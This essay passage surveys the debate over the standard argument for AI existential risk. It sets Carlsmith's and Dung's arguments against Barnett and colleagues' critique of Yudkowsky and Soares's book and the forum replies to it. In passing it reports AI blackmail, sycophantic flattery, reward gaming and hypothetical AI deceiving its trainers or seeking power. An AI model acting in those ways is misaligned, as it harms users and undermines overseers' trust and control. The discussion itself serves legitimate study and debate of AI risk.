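Academic philosophers have also begun to write the case down. Leonard Dung's "The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI" (2024) has an outline much like Carlsmith's. It argues that by 2100 it will be possible to build AI that could disempower humanity, that people will build it, that some of it will be misaligned, and that misaligned AI will try to take power. Carlsmith multiplied the probabilities of his premises and got about 5%, whereas Dung presents his premises as an argument that humanity *will* lose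 power. In May 2024 someone added Dung's paper to the forum thread as a late answer to the question, and Barnett replied briefly.

Adam Bales, William D'Alessandro and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini surveyed the subject for the journal *Philosophy Compass* in 2024, focusing on two influential arguments. The first is about power-seeking and covers much the same ground as Carlsmith's report. The second is that human-level AI will lead rapidly to AI far beyond human ability, the intelligence explosion of the earlier case. Ngo and Carlsmith had both relied less on that premise, so a philosopher who learns the subject from this survey gets a mixture of the old case and the new one.

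By November 2025, Barnett was responding to a different text, Yudkowsky and Soares's book. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complained that there was still "no standard argument to respond to", but they thought the book came closer than anything else to a canonical case. Barnett had by then founded an AI company, Mechanize, with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu. According to the launch announcement quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *You Better Mechanize*, the company develops virtual work environments, and its stated long-term goal is to make it possible to automate all valuable work in the economy.

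| Who | Purpose | Text they worked from |
|---|---|---|
| Grace, 2022 | Criticism | Her own reconstruction |
| DeepMind alignment team, 2022 | Recording agreement item by item | Yudkowsky's list |
| Superforecasters, 2023 | Estimating probabilities | Carlsmith's 2021 report |
| Barnett, 2023 | A planned critique | Cotra's essay and "Scheming AIs" |
| Bales and colleagues, 2024 | A survey for philosophers | Arguments about power-seeking and an intelligence explosion |
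| Barnett and colleagues, 2025 | Criticism | Yudkowsky and Soares's book |

People who want explicit premises or probabilities tend to use Carlsmith, while people who want to argue with confident pessimists choose Yudkowsky. The choice makes a large difference, because a reader can reject Yudkowsky's list completely and still agree with Carlsmith about the size of the risk. One LessWrong critic, in *Most arguments for AI Doom are either bad or weak*, called the list "almost the canonical example" of a bad argument because it makes a long series of claims without organising them into an argument. The same critic put the chance of doom at 2–20%, which they considered very low, but both of Carlsmith's estimates, 5% and more than 10%, are compatible with that range.

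### The charge that the book can't be tested

Barnett and colleagues want a theory of deep learning that makes predictions about systems people can study now. They don't ask for an example of a superintelligence that has already gone wrong. But they argue that nobody can refute a theory in practice if it only makes predictions about future superintelligences. In the book's main chapter on misalignment, they counted about 800 words of dialogue between aliens, more than 1,400 words about the invented chatbot Mink, and effectively no empirical research.

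The book's online supplement lists real incidents in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail, xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", and an update made ChatGPT flatter its users excessively. Yudkowsky and Soares say one would expect such behavior from AIs with alien drives. Barnett and colleagues answer that blackmail, antisemitism and flattery are all distinctly human, so the incidents fit a theory of human drives better.

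Barnett and colleagues also object to how little weight the supplement gives to good behaviour. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a chatbot trained to sound friendly will sound friendly whatever its real goals are. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a coworker who brings home-made cookies to the office plans to poison everyone. That is possible, but they think nobody should take it seriously without specific evidence. The comparison is persuasive partly because people have long experience of coworkers and know that those who bring cookies are almost never poisoners. Nobody has comparable experience of AIs able to take over, which is a reason to be uncertain about their motives but not to assume the worst.

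A LessWrong user called S.K. replied to the essay almost line by line. S.K. thought some behaviour really was alien, such as GPT-4o's preoccupation with spirals and the state of "spiritual bliss" that Claude models reach when they talk to each other. These habits are strange, but it isn't clear that they are drives an AI would act on if it had more power. S.K. also argued that human-like drives would be little comfort, given what people have done to one another. Like Harms, S.K. thought that AIs too weak to take over gain nothing by plotting. If so, both sides should expect no plots from such AIs.

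Other replies came in early 2026, in a discussion of *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* on the Effective Altruism Forum. One participant defended arguments that don't rely on experiments, saying that there are reasons to think some dangerous behaviour will appear only in very capable systems, and that critics dismiss small laboratory versions of it as artificial. The participant also argued that if a person can work out how an AI might deceive its trainers, a more capable AI might too.

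This is a fair reply to anyone who considers the argument worthless without experiments, but it doesn't justify near-certainty. The optimists' position is also easier to refute. If the next few generations of AI become steadily harder to control, the optimists will have been shown to be wrong, but if those generations behave well, Yudkowsky and Soares can say that the real test is still to come.

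Barnett and colleagues also gave a new version of the objection to the evolution analogy. Natural selection can change only the genome, which contains nothing that an animal learns during its life, whereas gradient descent adjusts every connection in a network. They inferred that developers have much finer control over the goals an AI develops. A commenter on the essay's forum discussion answered that developers hardly use this control, which is useful only to people who know which changes to make. Developers choose a fairly simple scoring rule and a standard procedure for updating the network, and a genome could encode instructions just as simple.

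Some of the argument was about financial motives. Nick Laing, who found the essay's arguments reasonable, had trouble reading them in good faith because the three men's business depends on speeding up AI. Yarrow Bouchard pointed out that MIRI's staff are paid by donors who fear AI, so the suspicion applies to both sides. Barnett admitted that he stood to profit far more from his views than Yudkowsky did from his, but said he had formed them before he had any plan to start a company. His 2023 forum question supports this claim, since it already lists most of the disagreements in the essay.

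### Answering the wrong version

Another participant, Tristan Katz, was broadly convinced that AI is dangerous but didn't think the book made the case especially well. He wished Barnett and colleagues had answered the best version of the argument, even if they had to assemble it from several texts. He thought alien drives were a distraction, because a superintelligence would be dangerous if it pursued any goal that left out much of what people collectively want. He thought the same of a single superintelligent human with selfish preferences.

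Bouchard replied that this was a different argument, which Yudkowsky and Soares would almost certainly reject. Bouchard thought it was easy to go from strengthening someone's position to inventing a new one that merely resembles it. But Bouchard agreed with Katz that refuting the book would not refute everyone who works on AI safety.

Both complaints are reasonable, and without a canon critics can hardly avoid them. If they answer a published text, they will be told that it isn't the best version of the argument. If they build a better version, they will be told that nobody holds it. Grace risked the second complaint and labelled her reconstruction as her own. Barnett and colleagues risked the first, but their essay is less clear about its scope, because they say at the start that they want to engage with their critics in general and end with a verdict on two authors.

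Treating the book as everyone's view also leads to errors. In the 2023 thread, Greenblatt put the chance of an AI takeover at perhaps 25% and thought literal extinction was unlikely even if a takeover happened. He therefore disagreed with the claim that would become the book's title, although he was working on ways to prevent AI takeovers. Barnett listed points on which he expected to disagree with most of the forum, including the "one critical try" and near-perfect coordination among AIs. Both are on Yudkowsky's list, and the DeepMind team had disagreed among themselves about the second. So even before the book came out, Barnett was attributing some of Yudkowsky's premises to a whole community.

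A canon chosen after the fact also hides earlier changes of mind, as Kuhn found with science textbooks. Someone who first meets the case in the 2025 book will not learn that recursive self-improvement was once Yudkowsky's main reason to expect a sudden jump. Bouchard, who does not admire MIRI, wrote that its core views had formed around 2005 and had not changed since. But MIRI's views did change on self-improvement and on how hard it would be to specify human values, so Bouchard's account makes MIRI look more consistent and more stubborn than it has been.

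Credit can also go to the wrong people. One forum participant recalled someone praising MIRI or Yudkowsky for predicting how modern AI systems would misbehave, and responded by citing older experiments. In 1998, two years before MIRI existed, researchers published work on a simulated cyclist that they had rewarded for riding towards a goal. They had not penalised it for riding away, so it earned reward by circling 20 to 50 metres from its starting point. In another experiment, published in 2004, a Lego robot rewarded for staying on a track drove forwards and backwards along one straight section. The same participant warned readers not to mistake familiarity with a field's known problems for foresight. The experiments show only that systems exploit badly designed rewards. Hubinger and colleagues have a better claim to credit for the later argument that a network could acquire goals of its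 own.

### Does having many authors protect the case?

Ngo had raised the opposite worry in *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* (2019), that the field had too many arguments for the same conclusion. Extra arguments normally make a conclusion more likely, but weak arguments are easy to invent, and a single strong argument gives stronger support than all the weak ones. He wrote that when a field keeps its conclusions while its reasons for them change, that is a warning sign of motivated reasoning. He called this weak evidence, and thought it made clarifying the central arguments more important.

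Erdil has made a stronger version of this complaint. He says most economists would give roughly the same reasons why tariffs are harmful, whereas people who fear AI share a belief but disagree about why they hold it, so whenever critics refute one argument, somebody offers another. Some people do reason in a way that fits this complaint. The LessWrong post *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* rejects the 2025 book's argument from evolution and says the arguments its author has seen on both sides are bad. Its author still thinks AI will probably kill or disempower everyone unless people design it specifically not to, or never build it.

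The comparison with tariffs is generous, because economists have a lot of data on them and nobody has observed a superintelligence. A new field may also contain several groups who worry about different things. *Three camps in AI x-risk discussions* separates "doomers", who are confident in one model of how AI leads to catastrophe, from "worriers", whose estimates of the risk range from below 0.1% to above 90%. Some worriers want to speed up AGI research to learn how to align it, and others consider that reckless. People who disagree this much hardly have a shared conclusion to protect.

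Some of the arguments also describe separate dangers. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* includes one that doesn't require misaligned AI. People who agree about what is good in today's world might choose very different futures if AI gave them far more power, and some of those futures would be catastrophic by other people's standards. The obvious objection is that this applies to anything that makes people more powerful. None of the four restatements relies on this argument, so refuting all four would not refute it.

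Whether this protects the case unfairly depends on what people do with their estimates. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are ten independent ways for AI to cause a catastrophe and each has a 3% chance. The chance of at least one is

1 − 0.97¹⁰ ≈ 26%

If a critic shows that one of them is impossible, the total falls only from 26% to 24%, and a worried person can honestly say that little has changed. If the critic eliminates five, it should fall to 14%. If all ten depend on AIs having long-term goals, a good argument against that premise would remove nearly all the risk. Someone whose estimate stays at 26% in all three cases is no longer relying on the ten arguments.

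A critic can run this test on a person who has put premises in writing, but not on a whole community. Carlsmith gave a probability for each of his premises, and Bensinger named breakthroughs in alignment or coordination as the developments that would overturn his argument. Yudkowsky and Soares are harder to test this way because their book has no numbered premises or probabilities.

Critics don't have a single standard text either. *Against doom and pause AI* collects essays by various sceptics, beginning with "On Those Undefeatable Arguments for AI Doom", and calls the collection a "canon". These sceptics have their own reasons for expecting AI to be safe, and if one of those reasons fails, they too should become a little less confident.
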